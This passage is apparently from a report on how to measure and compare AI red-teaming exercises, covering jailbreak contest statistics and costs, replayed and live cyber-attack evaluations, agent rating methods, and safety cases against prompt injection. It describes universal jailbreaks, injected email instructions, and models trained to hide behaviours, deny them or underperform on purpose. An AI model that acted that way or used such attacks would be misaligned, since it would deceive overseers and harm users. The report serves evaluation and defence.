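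Most of the players who solved the last challenge were among the strongest. Of those who solved at least ten challenges, 58.9% solved the last one, compared with 1.1% of the rest. This comparison is slightly circular because the last challenge counts towards the ten, but the overlap can be removed using the published counts. Of the 123 players who solved all ten of the other challenges, 72 (59%) also solved the last, compared with two of the remaining 94 (2%).

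Imagine two contests with that same final challenge. If 80% of the players in the first contest came from the stronger group, about 47% of all its players would solve the challenge. If only 20% of the players in the second contest came from that group, about 13% would solve it. The second contest's defence would look far better even though the two defences were identical. Organisers can reduce this problem by reporting results separately for each skill level.

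Prizes affect what attackers try to do. The contest run by Nasr and colleagues rewarded short attacks, while Gray Swan's second contest rewarded hidden ones, so the participants had different goals.

### Time, cost and distinct flaws

Some evaluators report the effort needed for the first break instead of a success rate. In its 2025 report, AISI describes two models released six months apart. Its experts needed ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the older model and more than seven hours on the newer one. The ten-minute attack used a publicly known weakness, so the figure leaves out the work of discovering it. The fortyfold difference shows that an expert could no longer rely on a ready-made attack, but it doesn't show that the newer model was 40 times as hard to break from scratch.

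AISI's later test of GPT-5.5 took six hours and produced a jailbreak for hacking requests, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Because the requests were for hacking, the six hours are not comparable with the seven hours for biology. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, and AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked, so the six-hour figure may not apply to the version the public used.

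Solve times also need a clear starting point. In the contest that Bozdemir and colleagues studied, the median player took about 19 minutes (0.32 hours) to solve a first challenge after opening one. The median was 13.6 hours when measured from the start of the contest, mostly because people joined at different times. Both medians leave out everyone who never solved anything, and an average that covers only successful attackers makes a defence look weaker than it is.

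Expert hours are also hard to compare with computing time. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 A100 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, and there is no obvious way to convert that into hours of expert work.

Results can be compared in dollars, but the amounts depend on which costs evaluators include. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI estimates that finding a universal jailbreak would cost $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It found none for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one, if one exists, would probably cost more than $14,000. These figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit and combines its techniques at random. FAR.AI found that other ways of estimating the cost changed the dollar amounts but not the order of the models, so the ranking is more reliable than the amounts.

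*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) proposes combining success and effort in one score. An attack that succeeds on its first query counts in full, and a slower success counts for less the more queries it needs. A score of 50% could therefore mean that half the attacks worked immediately and the rest failed, or that all of them worked slowly. A graph of the success rate at different query budgets would show the difference.

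Counting distinct flaws brings its own difficulties. FAR.AI tried 1,000 random combinations of jailbreak techniques and 500 that an experienced red-teamer had chosen.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (2%) | 231 (46%) |

Grok had 3.5 times as many jailbreaks as Gemini in the random search but only 1.7 times as many in the expert's set, so the size of the gap depends on how the attacks were chosen. The attacks all combine techniques from the same set of 67, and one repair might stop dozens of them, so Grok's 385 jailbreaks are not 385 separate flaws. A count of flaws would be more informative if evaluators grouped all the attacks that a single repair would stop.

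### What an exercise should report

An exercise meant only to find flaws doesn't need a comparable rate, because one working attack proves that a flaw exists. Anyone who does publish a rate needs to explain how they calculated it. Chouldechova and colleagues found that many jailbreak studies define their rates ambiguously, and that readers often cannot correct an unfair comparison afterwards without detailed records. Their recommendations and those of Nguyen and colleagues, together with the problems that the contests and AISI's tests reveal, suggest this minimum list:

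- **Success:** the exact criterion, who or what judged it, and the judge's error rates for each system and type of attack.
- **Unit:** whether the rate counts attempts, requests, scenarios, models or attackers, with the raw numbers.
- **Goals:** what attackers had to achieve, how the organisers chose those goals, and whether one attack had to work on several of them.
- **Budget:** the permitted tries, time, computing and money, the rule for stopping, and results at more than one budget.
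- **Baseline:** how often the plain request succeeds with the same number of tries.
- **System:** the version, settings, tools and safeguards in use, and any changes during the exercise.
- **Access:** what attackers knew about the defence, and whether they could see scores, reasoning or the model's internals.
- **Attackers:** how many took part, how the organisers recruited them, their experience, and results by level of skill.
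- **Incentives:** what earned money or points, and what earned nothing.
- **Effort:** when the clock started, which costs the total includes, and how many attackers never succeeded.
- **Repetition:** how much results varied between runs, and whether other researchers can check the record of each attempt.

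## How can an exercise be made repeatable without making it static?

To repeat an exercise, organisers have to hold something constant, but the more they hold constant, the less the two sides can adapt. What they should hold constant depends on what they want to learn. Replaying a recorded attack shows whether a change to the defence helps against that attack. Rerunning the same set-up with fresh attackers shows how much the result varies from one attack to the next. Replicating the exercise with a different network, set of tasks or attacker shows whether the finding depended on the original ones.

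### Replay, rerun and replication

*Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) uses pure replay. A model receives raw Windows event logs from recordings of 106 real attack procedures and must report the exact times of the malicious events, without any hints. Every model sees the same evidence, so their scores are easy to compare. But the attack is over before the model starts, so a defender that would have stopped the intruder early gets no credit for it.

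A recording contains only the moves the attacker made against the original defence. If the recorded attacker used a stolen password and the new defence changes all the passwords, the replayed attack fails. But a live attacker might look for the new passwords, as the attacker facing Opus 4.6 did.

A defence can also pass a replay test by fitting the recording too closely. The chipmaker NVIDIA and the security company CrowdStrike had AI agents write detection rules, which raise an alert when certain activity appears in a network's logs. A rule passed the replay test if it detected the recorded attack that the agents had used to write it. NVIDIA reports that the companies then tested the passing rules on eight new attacks from the same family. Five of the 11 rules from a system built on NVIDIA's open models caught at least one new attack, as did ten of the 35 rules from a rival system that used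 a leading closed model. The remaining 31 of the 46 rules missed all eight attacks.

A company would use such rules together, and each set did much better than its average rule. Among the rules that did not also react to harmless activity, the open system's together caught all eight attacks and the rival's caught seven. NVIDIA emphasises that a larger share of its own system's rules worked on new attacks (45% against 29%), but with so few rules the difference could easily be due to chance. NVIDIA calls the results directional because it tested only one family of attacks.

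If the attacker can adapt in each rerun, no two runs are the same, so evaluators need many runs to tell whether a defender has improved. Suppose a defender stops 12 of 20 live attacks before an update and 15 of 20 afterwards. Even if the update did nothing, chance would produce an improvement at least this large about one time in five. If the evaluators had replayed the same 20 attacks, they could have checked which ones the defender newly stopped after the update and which it no longer stopped.

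The choice of attacker can matter far more than chance. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (2026) examines a simulated network for testing automated defenders, where scores closer to zero are better. One defender scored −136 against the benchmark's standard attacker and −843 against another, called Wrecker, with the same random seeds (the numbers that fix a simulation's chance events) in both tests. Three published rankings of defenders used only the standard attacker, and this limit isn't noted alongside any of them. The benchmark's organisers had also tested the top teams' defenders against stealthier and more aggressive attackers, but papers citing the leaderboard leave that out.

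In a replication, researchers change such things on purpose. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) tests a defence that lures AI attackers away from a real service and into an isolated copy. Without the lure, Opus 4.8 broke into the real service on 26 of 40 tasks, and an attacker called ARTEX did so on 20. With a fixed version of the lure, Opus 4.8 got in on five tasks and ARTEX on none. The researchers then tested 20 tasks they had not used to develop the defence, and saw no break-ins to the real service.

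They do not compare rates between the two sets of tasks, because the tasks differ. They also call the comparison between attackers descriptive, since the two attackers used different software and faced different plans. The replication therefore supports the claim that the lure reduces break-ins, but it does not support any particular percentage.

### An attacker that writes the answer key

Dreadnode, an AI security company, has built a system that combines live attacks with replay. Jayson Grace and Martin Wendiggensen presented it as Ares at the Black Hat security conference in 2026. They wanted a better way to grade defenders, which have to find the right events, put them in order and recommend the right repairs. Evaluators need to know what happened in the attack to check those answers. People usually write the answer key in advance, but that doesn't work when an AI attacker takes a different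 route each time.

Ares builds its marking scheme from the attack itself. Its AI red team, a planner and seven specialised agents, starts with a few network addresses and tries to take control of a simulated company network. Ordinary programs read the raw output of the agents' tools and record only the discoveries they can confirm, so the system ignores an agent's claim to control part of the network if the output doesn't support it. When the attack ends, software turns the confirmed actions and the state of the network into the marking scheme.

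The blue team has a planner and four agents, which see only logs and alerts. They earn marks for identifying the attackers' techniques and the traces they left, for backing up their findings with evidence, and for reconstructing the timeline.

Dreadnode also saves the logs of each attack. A replay engine later feeds them into a copy of the original monitoring system at their original pace, so the blue team can't tell the replay from a live network. Only the defender changes between replays. The pace matters because the blue team sometimes had to wait two or three minutes for a leading model to answer, and by then the attack had moved on. A benchmark that supplied all the logs at once would not have revealed this weakness.

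Over six cycles, the blue team reviewed its scores and rewrote its own instructions and tools. Dreadnode reports the following results for the attacks the team practised on and for a separate set held out from practice.

| Measure | Practice attacks, before and after | Held-out attacks, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 55% → 75% | 54% → 72% |
| Timeline accuracy | 17% → 72% | 20% → 68% |
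| Techniques identified | 42% → 58% | 25% → 62% |
| Traces identified | 65% → 73% | 45% → 65% |

The overall score rose almost as much on the held-out attacks, so the blue team had not just memorised the practice set. Dreadnode attributes most of the improvement in timelines to having the blue team predict the attackers' next move each time it called a model. The average cost of an investigation also fell by about a quarter, from about $2.13. But these are the developer's own figures. The same red-team system also presumably produced both sets of attacks, so a different attacker might expose weaknesses that neither set did.

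The answer key covers only what the red team did, so a defender gets no credit for noticing a flaw the attackers missed. It can also include actions that leave no trace. In Dreadnode's demonstration, the blue team saw the attackers request an encrypted login ticket, but the attackers then cracked it on their own machine, which created no logs on the network.

Replay suits Ares because its blue team only investigates. The team can recommend disabling an account but can't disable one, so nothing it does would have changed the attack. A defender that could block traffic would need a live rerun, because the attacker might respond to the block.

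### Scripts and generated networks

The ATT&CK Evaluations, run by the US non-profit MITRE, are a well-known example of a scripted exercise. MITRE picks a known hacking group and imitates its methods, step by step, on networks protected by different companies' products. It then publishes what each product detected at each step. Customers can compare the products because they all face the same steps. MITRE also releases attack plans that others can use to repeat a test.

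Critics object that companies learn in advance which group MITRE will imitate and can prepare for it. MITRE doesn't rank the products, so several companies can each cite favourable numbers and claim to have won. Early rounds did not penalise false alarms, which favoured products that flagged almost everything. MITRE has since begun testing for false alarms. The script also doesn't look for another way in when a product blocks a step, so a good result is weak evidence of how the product would perform against an attacker who would.

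Another problem with a network that never changes is that an AI attacker may have read the solution. Dreadnode adapted its network from Game of Active Directory, a public practice network with published walkthroughs. Dreadnode's software generates variants that keep the same routes to the goal but change the passwords, the directory structure and the names of domains, machines and people. A memorised password therefore no longer works, but a model can still benefit from remembering the general route, such as which type of flaw leads to which.

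Dreadnode estimates that its network allows about 240,000 different attacks. It multiplies about 300 basic routes by 20 ways of pushing the attacker away from its preferred choices, five variations that include failures, and eight ways of branching out. Many of these attacks must be very similar, so the total overstates the variety. But including failures is useful because many real intruders get into one machine and no further.

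Evaluators can rule out recall by using unpublished flaws. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* warns that success against a known flaw may reflect memory as well as skill. It also says that an open-ended search for new flaws in live software can't serve as a benchmark, because the results depend on luck, timing, tools and the choice of system.

Writing new scenarios by hand is slow. *AEGIS* (Tung, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that two attack paths for CIDeX 2025, a three-day exercise, took expert red-teamers up to 30 person-months. The system it describes uses language models to find possible attacks on each machine, tests each attack separately, and then searches for a sequence that reaches the goal. The paper says this cuts the work from months to days. Participants rated the generated paths about as believable and challenging as those written by people. These ratings don't establish that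 two paths are equally hard, which organisers would need to know before replacing one with the other.

Generated scenarios can also be impossible to solve. *ScenarioForge* (2026) describes software that deploys and checks each exercise before anyone uses it. In one test, the software built a working network from all 50 descriptions, while a leading model that wrote the set-up directly built at most 41. Other researchers also need access to an exercise's network to rerun it. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) say in *AgentCyberRange* that a shortage of open, reproducible multi-machine networks is holding back evaluation.

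### How CyberArena rates its agents

When both sides adapt, an agent's results depend on its opponents, so organisers often publish ratings that account for who played whom. CyberArena, the attack-defence contest with 12 AI agents, rates agents on attack, defence and availability. These abilities can't be observed directly, so CyberArena uses a statistical model to estimate the values that best explain the match results.

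According to 机器之心, the model accounts for each task's difficulty and how well the task separates strong agents from weak ones. It also accounts for each agent's strengths with particular kinds of flaw, the round, and what happened in the previous round. Capturing a flag from a good defender on a hard task should therefore raise an agent's attack rating more than an easy capture would.

Twelve agents can form 66 pairs, and playing every pair on all 40 tasks would take 2,640 matches. CyberArena needed only 466. The researchers used 48 matches to get rough estimates, then continued in batches of 24, choosing the matches they expected to be most informative and updating the estimates after each batch. A match between the best and worst agents would usually teach them little, because they could already predict the winner. Two agents joined late, in batches 15 and 18, and the ranking soon settled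 again.

Each agent's score has a 90% credible interval, a range that has a 90% chance of containing the true score if the statistical model's assumptions are right. The interval accounts for the limited number of matches but not for mistakes in those assumptions. For example, if some agents remember the public flaws behind many of the tasks, their scores may be too high, and more matches on the same tasks would not correct this.

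### The Bradley–Terry model

The researchers checked their ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which is much simpler and uses only the outcomes of matches. It gives each agent a positive number for its strength. If agent A has strength *a* and agent B has strength *b*, then

P(A beats B) = *a* / (*a* + *b*).

Suppose A wins 15 of 20 matches against B, and B wins 12 of 18 against C. If C's strength is set at 1, B's strength is 2, because B wins two matches for each one it loses to C. A wins three for each one it loses to B, so A's strength is three times B's, or 6. The model predicts that A would beat C in 6/7 of their matches, or about 86%, although the two have never met.

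The prediction could be wrong, because C might know how to exploit the one kind of flaw that A never repairs, and win half of their matches. The model could then fit the results only approximately, whatever strengths it assigned. CyberArena's three abilities can capture some of these differences, since an agent can be strong in attack and weak in defence.

The researchers compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. A τ of 1 means that the rankings are identical, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other. The result was 0.85, which means that about 61 of the 66 pairs were in the same order and about five were reversed.

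The reversed pairs included the top two, with CyberArena's own ranking model putting GPT-5.6 Sol first and Bradley–Terry putting Claude Opus 5 first. Opus 5 won three of their direct matches, lost two and drew three, and the difference between them was not statistically significant (p = 0.41). The high overall agreement shows that the ranking depends little on the choice of ranking model. It is weaker evidence that the ranking would hold on other tasks, because both ranking models used the same matches.

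A ranked list can hide ties of this kind. *CoArena* (2026), which describes a contest for agents that operate computers, recommends publishing a range of possible ranks for each agent. In its example with five agents, a few hundred votes were enough to distinguish the best from the worst, but not to separate agents with adjacent ranks.

### Comparing ratings over time

A Bradley–Terry strength is meaningful only relative to the other strengths. If we multiplied the strengths 6, 2 and 1 by ten, every prediction would stay the same. Likewise, the ratings in a contest might not change if all the agents improved equally. A contest's ratings therefore can't show whether this year's agents are better than last year's.

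机器之心 argues that this kind of contest can never become too easy because the opponents improve along with the agent, but that is true only while matches still produce winners. If two agents defend perfectly, they will draw every time, and their ratings won't show which is the better attacker.

To compare ratings over time, organisers can keep some opponents fixed. Suppose they preserve B, which has a strength of 2, and next year a new agent, D, beats it in 18 of 20 matches. D wins nine matches for each one it loses, so its strength is nine times B's, or 18. D should then beat last year's A, which has a strength of 6, about 75% of the time. For this to work, B's model, instructions, tools and computing budget have to stay the same.

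*A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogame* (2026) uses fixed opponents to compare agents at board games. Four combinations of model and software each played the same two opponents from matching starting positions. According to the paper, the results describe performance against those opponents only. In security, a fixed opponent might never use the attack that would expose a new defender's main weakness, so organisers need several opponents that behave differently.

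Fixed opponents also become less useful with age. Developers can tune an agent to beat them, and once every new agent wins all its matches against them, those matches no longer show which new agent is better. Organisers can add stronger reference opponents before this happens and run both sets together for a while, which links the old ratings to the new. They also need opponents that will remain available, so an open-weight model they store themselves is safer than one that a company can withdraw. *Game Arena* (2026), which ranks language models at games such as chess and poker, leaves for future work the problem of keeping rankings comparable as the available models change.

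Organisers can preserve the opponents' work instead. In *SWE-Duel* (2026), coding agents set tasks for one another, and the existing agents' tasks and match results stay in use when a new agent joins. This makes many new matches unnecessary, but the reused tasks are not aimed at the newcomer's weaknesses.

### A protocol for repeatable exercises

Organisers who want to test an AI defender could combine these methods in the following way:

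1. Fix the rules before the first run, including the goal, scoring, budget, number of runs and grounds for discarding one. For *Evolution Under Fire* (2026), a study of safeguards for AI agents, researchers finalised every defence before running the adaptive attacks. They recorded incomplete runs as invalid, so a crash could not count as a successful defence.

2. Include a control model in every session, with the same version, instructions and tools each time. If its results change a great deal, something in the exercise has probably changed, such as the network or the skill of the attackers.

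3. Restore the network before each run. RAND saw one AI model save time and money by using the progress that a different model had left behind. Test each defender against several live attacks, and use more than one type of attacker.

4. Save full logs of both sides' actions, the network's state and the models' settings. The logs also need to show why a run ended, as *ACEA*'s do for every round. *Beyond Success Rate* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9.4% on a set of hacking tasks after refusing 90.6% of the attempts, so it apparently solved every one it did not refuse. The researchers ran the GPT-5.6 models again after OpenAI had verified their account, but the logs did not record the account's status.

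5. Use replays to develop and debug the defender, then measure it in live runs on scenarios that its developers have never seen. Some of these should require a different route to the goal, since new names and passwords alone leave the old route in place. Once developers have seen a hidden scenario, use it for practice and replace it with a new one.

6. Release enough of the rules, software and old scenarios for another group to repeat the exercise with its own attackers and network. If the defender's advantage disappears there, compare the logs and change one thing at a time to find out why.

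## What can an exercise prove in a safety case?

A test result helps someone decide whether to deploy an AI system only if they can explain how the result bears on that decision. A safety case sets out that explanation in full so that others can check it for mistakes. Live exercises can supply some of its strongest evidence, but an exercise that finds no flaws may be strong evidence or none at all, depending on how often it would have found a flaw in an unsafe system.

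### A safety case for an email assistant

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the three parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence is something that establishes facts, such as test results. An argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. Reviewers then look for rebuttals, which are reasons the claim could be false despite the evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) emphasises that the claim always concerns one use in one setting.

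Suppose a company wants to give its staff an AI agent that reads their email, searches company files and drafts replies. Anyone can email an employee, so anyone can attempt a prompt injection. The company's main claim might be that for the next three months, with the current safeguards, prompt injection will cause serious data leaks at a rate of less than one a year.

One published template for this kind of argument, *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), shows how a developer could argue that safeguards keep the risk from malicious users below a set limit. The table adapts its outline to the email assistant.

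| Supporting claim | Evidence | Possible rebuttal |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers can reach the agent only through email, and the worst they can cause is a data leak | A list of everything the agent can read and do | The agent also reads calendar invitations, which nobody tested |
| The test attackers were at least as capable as real ones | Their experience, pay, time and access, and the share of planted flaws they found | They all used the same attack software |
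| The company tested the system it will run | Records of the model version, settings and filters | The model's provider has since updated it |
| Attacks succeed too rarely to cause one leak a year | Live campaigns against the agent and a benchmark of known attacks | Someone may find a reusable attack and share it |
| Staff will notice a new attack and stop it in time | Alert records and practice drills | The data leaves within seconds and the agent's reply doesn't mention it |

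If the test attackers were as good as real ones and faced the same system, their success rate is a cautious estimate of the real attackers' rate. Multiplying that rate by the expected number of attacks gives the expected number of leaks, and a quick response limits the damage from any leak. If a rebuttal to this argument is true, the company has to find more evidence or make a weaker claim.

The template assumes that the developer has time to react to a new jailbreak, which isn't true in this example. Clymer and colleagues consider people who would need weeks of an AI system's help to cause large-scale harm. In their simulation, the risk took three months to pass the limit after a universal jailbreak appeared, and they allow the developer one month to respond. But an injected instruction can leak a file immediately, and they acknowledge that a developer probably couldn't respond quickly enough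 to such harms. The email company would therefore have to rely more on restricting what the agent can do.

### From test results to risk

The UK AI Security Institute describes a gap between testing safeguards and deciding what to do about the results. To close it, evaluators need to know what to measure and what score is good enough for a given level of risk. Clymer's team tries to do this by measuring effort. For each red-teamer, they plot the number of harmful requests answered against the time spent evading the safeguards.

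Suppose a malicious user needs answers to *r* requests and could use *Q* answers a day from an unprotected model. The work would take *r*/*Q* days. If getting past the safeguards takes an extra *E*(*r*) days, the template assumes that

P(success after *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days, with safeguards) = P(success after *r*/*Q* days, without them).

For example, someone with a 20% chance of success after 60 days without safeguards might need 90 days with them to have the same chance. Some people would give up before then. The developer estimates how long attackers are willing to persist, averages the chance of success over those times, and multiplies the result by the number of attempts a year and the damage each success would do. Most of these inputs come from expert judgement, and Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy with highly uncertain parameters. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical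 AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also says that red-teaming can measure how hard a dangerous capability is to reach, but relating this to overall risk needs more research.

The calculation for the email assistant is simpler. Suppose the company expects 2,000 malicious emails a year. It can keep leaks below one a year only if fewer than 0.05% of those emails succeed. The company runs a benchmark of 520 attacks, and none succeeds. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that this result puts a 95% upper limit of 0.57% on the success rate, which would still allow about 11 leaks a year. Lowering the limit to 0.05% would take about 6,000 independent tests with no successful attacks, and the limit would apply only to attacks like those in the benchmark.

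### How much a clean result is worth

Kaur, of APIsec Research Labs, compares two possibilities: the system is unsafe, or it is acceptable. Let *q*₁ be the chance that one run of a test finds harm if the system is unsafe, and *q*₀ the chance that it does so if the system is acceptable. If *n* independent runs all find nothing, the likelihood ratio is

Λ = [(1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀)]ⁿ.

The top of the fraction is the chance that an unsafe system passes one run, and the bottom is the chance that an acceptable system does. Multiplying the odds that the system is unsafe by Λ gives the new odds after the clean result. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio near 0 is strong evidence that the system is acceptable. Kaur also expresses the evidence in bits, calculated as |log₂ Λ|. Each bit in favour of safety halves the odds that the system is unsafe.

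The table shows three cases in which the system initially has a 50% chance of being unsafe.

| Test with a clean result | *q*₁ | *q*₀ | *n* | Λ | Evidence | Chance that the system is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark prompts | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 520 | 0.77 | 0.38 bits | 44% |
| Live campaign that mostly breaks unsafe systems | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.11 | 3.17 bits | 10% |
| Live campaign that breaks most systems of either kind | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0 bits | 50% |

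In the benchmark case, an unsafe system would pass all 520 prompts 59% of the time and an acceptable one 77% of the time, so a pass is weak evidence that the system is acceptable. The live campaign, with rates of 0.9 and 0.1, separates the two much better. One clean campaign at those rates provides about as much evidence as 4,400 clean prompts at the benchmark's rates.

When both rates are 0.9, attackers nearly always succeed whether the system is unsafe or acceptable, so a failure is just luck. A success is also uninformative, because a break multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by *q*₁/*q*₀, which is 1 when the rates are equal. For the campaign with rates of 0.9 and 0.1, the ratio is 9. In Gray Swan's first contest, attackers broke every model, so a single break could not distinguish the better models from the worse ones. The attackers' success rate against each model was more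 informative. Even if a success rate meets the conditions for a valid comparison set by Chouldechova and colleagues, we cannot know how much evidence a clean result provides without a second rate, from an acceptable system.

These rates are illustrative, and no one has measured them for a real exercise of this kind. Evaluators also have to decide before the test what counts as "unsafe". If they define it as a system that any skilled attacker can break within a day, their test may easily miss one that holds out for a week, even if a week is still too short.

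Kaur's rule is to deploy only if Λ is at most 1/(*L* × *O*₀), where *L* is how many times worse it would be to deploy an unsafe system than to delay unnecessarily, and *O*₀ is the odds before the test that the system is unsafe. With *L* = 100 and even odds, the limit is 0.01. Two clean campaigns with rates of 0.9 and 0.1 give a Λ of 1/81, which is slightly too high, but three give 1/729, which is low enough. If the company starts with odds of nine to one that the agent is unsafe, because attackers have broken most similar agents, the limit is 1/900 and it needs four clean campaigns.

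### Where benchmarks are enough

Kaur thinks people who call safety benchmarks nearly worthless are exaggerating. Results from a few hundred prompts can be good evidence when an unsafe system would fail often. The table shows how many independent prompts a system must complete without a failure, assuming an acceptable system fails half as often as an unsafe one.

| What a clean result achieves | Unsafe system fails 1% of the time | 0.1% | 0.01% |
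|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the odds that the system is unsafe | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Gives an unsafe system less than a 5% chance of passing | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Cuts the odds to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Cuts the odds to a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, is large enough for the first three at a failure rate of 1%, but for none of them at 0.1%. These figures assume that the acceptable system fails half as often as the unsafe one. Assuming it fails a hundredth as often makes only a modest difference, reducing the number of prompts needed to cut the odds to a tenth at the 0.1% rate from 4,602 to about 2,300.

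A benchmark could therefore show that well-known injections seldom work on the email assistant, or that it seldom puts confidential details in ordinary replies by mistake. A fixed sample of realistic emails is a sensible way to estimate how often accidental leaks happen, because they don't depend on an attacker learning from failures.

If an unsafe system fails 1% of the time, a test with one failure can still be evidence that a system is safe. Out of 520 prompts, an unsafe system would fail about five on average and an acceptable one between two and three. A single failure would therefore cut the odds that the system is unsafe to about a seventh of their previous value, and no failures would cut them to about a fourteenth. For rarer harms, one failure is evidence against the system, and stronger evidence than a clean result is in its favour. In either case, a company would have to fix a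 reusable attack, however good the average looked.

The prompts also have to resemble what the system will meet in use. Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and another benchmark to 9,089 real messages sent to chatbots. The benchmark prompts had a textual similarity of about 0.18 to one another and 0.06 to the real messages. Those messages were mostly ordinary requests, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could settle this.

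### Are the trials independent?

The formula treats every trial as an independent chance to find a flaw. Benchmark prompts often break this assumption because designers write many versions of the same few templates. A model that resists one version will probably resist the others, so testing them adds little evidence.

Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of prompts in each family and *ρ* is the correlation between results in the same family. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts provide about as much evidence as 153 independent ones. When comparing failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, this raises the likelihood ratio of a clean result from 0.07 to roughly 0.46, making it weaker evidence for the lower rate.

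Published results often leave out the details needed for this correction. In its 2023 report on Claude 2, Anthropic said that four of 328 prompts produced a response worse than a fixed refusal. But it had collected five responses to each prompt and did not say how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. That number matters more to users because they receive individual responses. In a preliminary review of nine documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result that gave exact numbers of both harmful cases and trials.

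In an adaptive exercise, the whole campaign is one trial, even if an expert sends 100 messages, each based on the last reply. Counting each message as a trial would turn 3.17 bits of evidence into 317, which is more certainty than any exercise could justify. A new trial requires a new attacker who starts from the beginning and knows nothing of the earlier attempts.

Separate campaigns can still share blind spots. Suppose each of five teams misses 10% of unsafe systems. If their misses are independent, an unsafe system has a 0.001% chance of passing all five campaigns. If all the misses come from one technique that none of the teams knows, the chance is still 10%, so five clean campaigns provide little more evidence of safety than one.

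Shared instructions can cause this kind of dependence. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave the same automated attacker 45 versions of its instructions, based on ones from real exercises, and launched 22,500 attacks on five models. Instructions that contained examples of harm tended to produce more successful attacks, while those that defined the harm produced fewer. Instructions also limit which harms an exercise can find, since attackers seldom look for harms they were not asked about. Two teams given the same instructions are therefore less independent than they seem. Google DeepMind recommends keeping the red team apart from the people who build the safeguards, to reduce the risk that both overlook the same weakness.

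### Measuring what a test would miss

To estimate *q*₁, evaluators need a positive control, a system they already know to be unsafe. The email company could make several copies of its agent and plant a flaw in each, for instance by switching off the filter for one type of attachment or going back to an older model with a known weakness. Red-teamers would attack these copies and the normal version without knowing which was which. The share of flawed copies they broke by using the planted flaw would estimate *q*₁.

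AI attackers make this easier, because they can repeat the same attack many times. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reports 400 runs by several models against a target with known flaws. Gemini Flash-Lite fully exploited the target in 85% of its runs and GPT-4o-mini in 56%. But Flash-Lite never reused login details it had found, so it would probably miss a flaw that required them. GPT-4o-mini succeeded less often but tried 98 different routes in 100 runs. A high *q*₁ for one flaw therefore doesn't mean a high *q*₁ for others.

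The way evaluators plant a flaw can also change the result. For *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues trained 56 models to have hidden habits, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, and to deny having them. An AI investigator identified the habit in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary chat, and in 58.0% with a tool that generated varied prompts for the model to continue. With the same tool, it succeeded in 86.6% of attempts on one group of models that had learned the habit from documents describing it. The tool helped much less with models that had learned from examples of the behaviour, so evaluators who tested it only on the first kind would greatly overrate it.

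Planted flaws are often easier to find than natural ones, as software testers have long complained. A flaw that an engineer adds in an afternoon is likely to be simple. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently in it, so the *q*₁ from a positive control may not apply to the real system.

Small samples add more uncertainty. If red-teamers break nine of ten flawed copies, the best estimate of *q*₁ is 0.9, but the 95% confidence interval extends down to about 0.56. If *q*₀ is 0.1, a clean campaign would cut the odds that the system is unsafe to a ninth if *q*₁ is 0.9, but only to about half if *q*₁ is 0.56. Secret tests are especially hard to repeat. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained some models to underperform on purpose and another team tried to identify them. The researchers could not estimate a detection rate because they had only ten models and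 one team of investigators, who could not repeat the game once they knew the answers.

Estimating *q*₀ is even harder, because evaluators would need a system they already knew to be acceptable. Kaur suggests using the highest plausible value for *q*₀, which is cautious because it makes the clean result look weaker.

### Estimating how many flaws remain

Planted flaws can also help estimate how many real ones remain. Mills proposed this for ordinary software in 1972. Suppose testers find eight of ten planted flaws and 16 real ones. If real flaws are equally easy to find, the testers found 80% of those too, so there were 20 in total and four remain. But if real flaws are harder to find and the testers found only 40% of them, there were 40 in total and 24 remain.

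Another method, capture–recapture, needs no planted flaws. Biologists use it to count animals: they catch and mark some, release them, and later see how many of a second catch have marks. To count flaws, two teams attack the same system separately and then compare their lists. If the teams find *n*₁ and *n*₂ flaws and *m* are on both lists, the estimated total is

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*.

Suppose one team finds 20 flaws in the email assistant's safeguards and a second team finds 15, with 10 in common. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so it presumably found about half of all the flaws. The estimated total is therefore 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. Together, the teams found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different flaws, which leaves an estimated five unseen.

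The estimate is less precise than it looks. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026), which uses the method to count betting markets, gives a version of the formula that corrects for small samples. For the two teams, it gives

(21 × 16 / 11) − 1 ≈ 29.5,

with a 95% interval from about 23 to 36. The teams have already found 25, so anywhere from none to 11 could remain.

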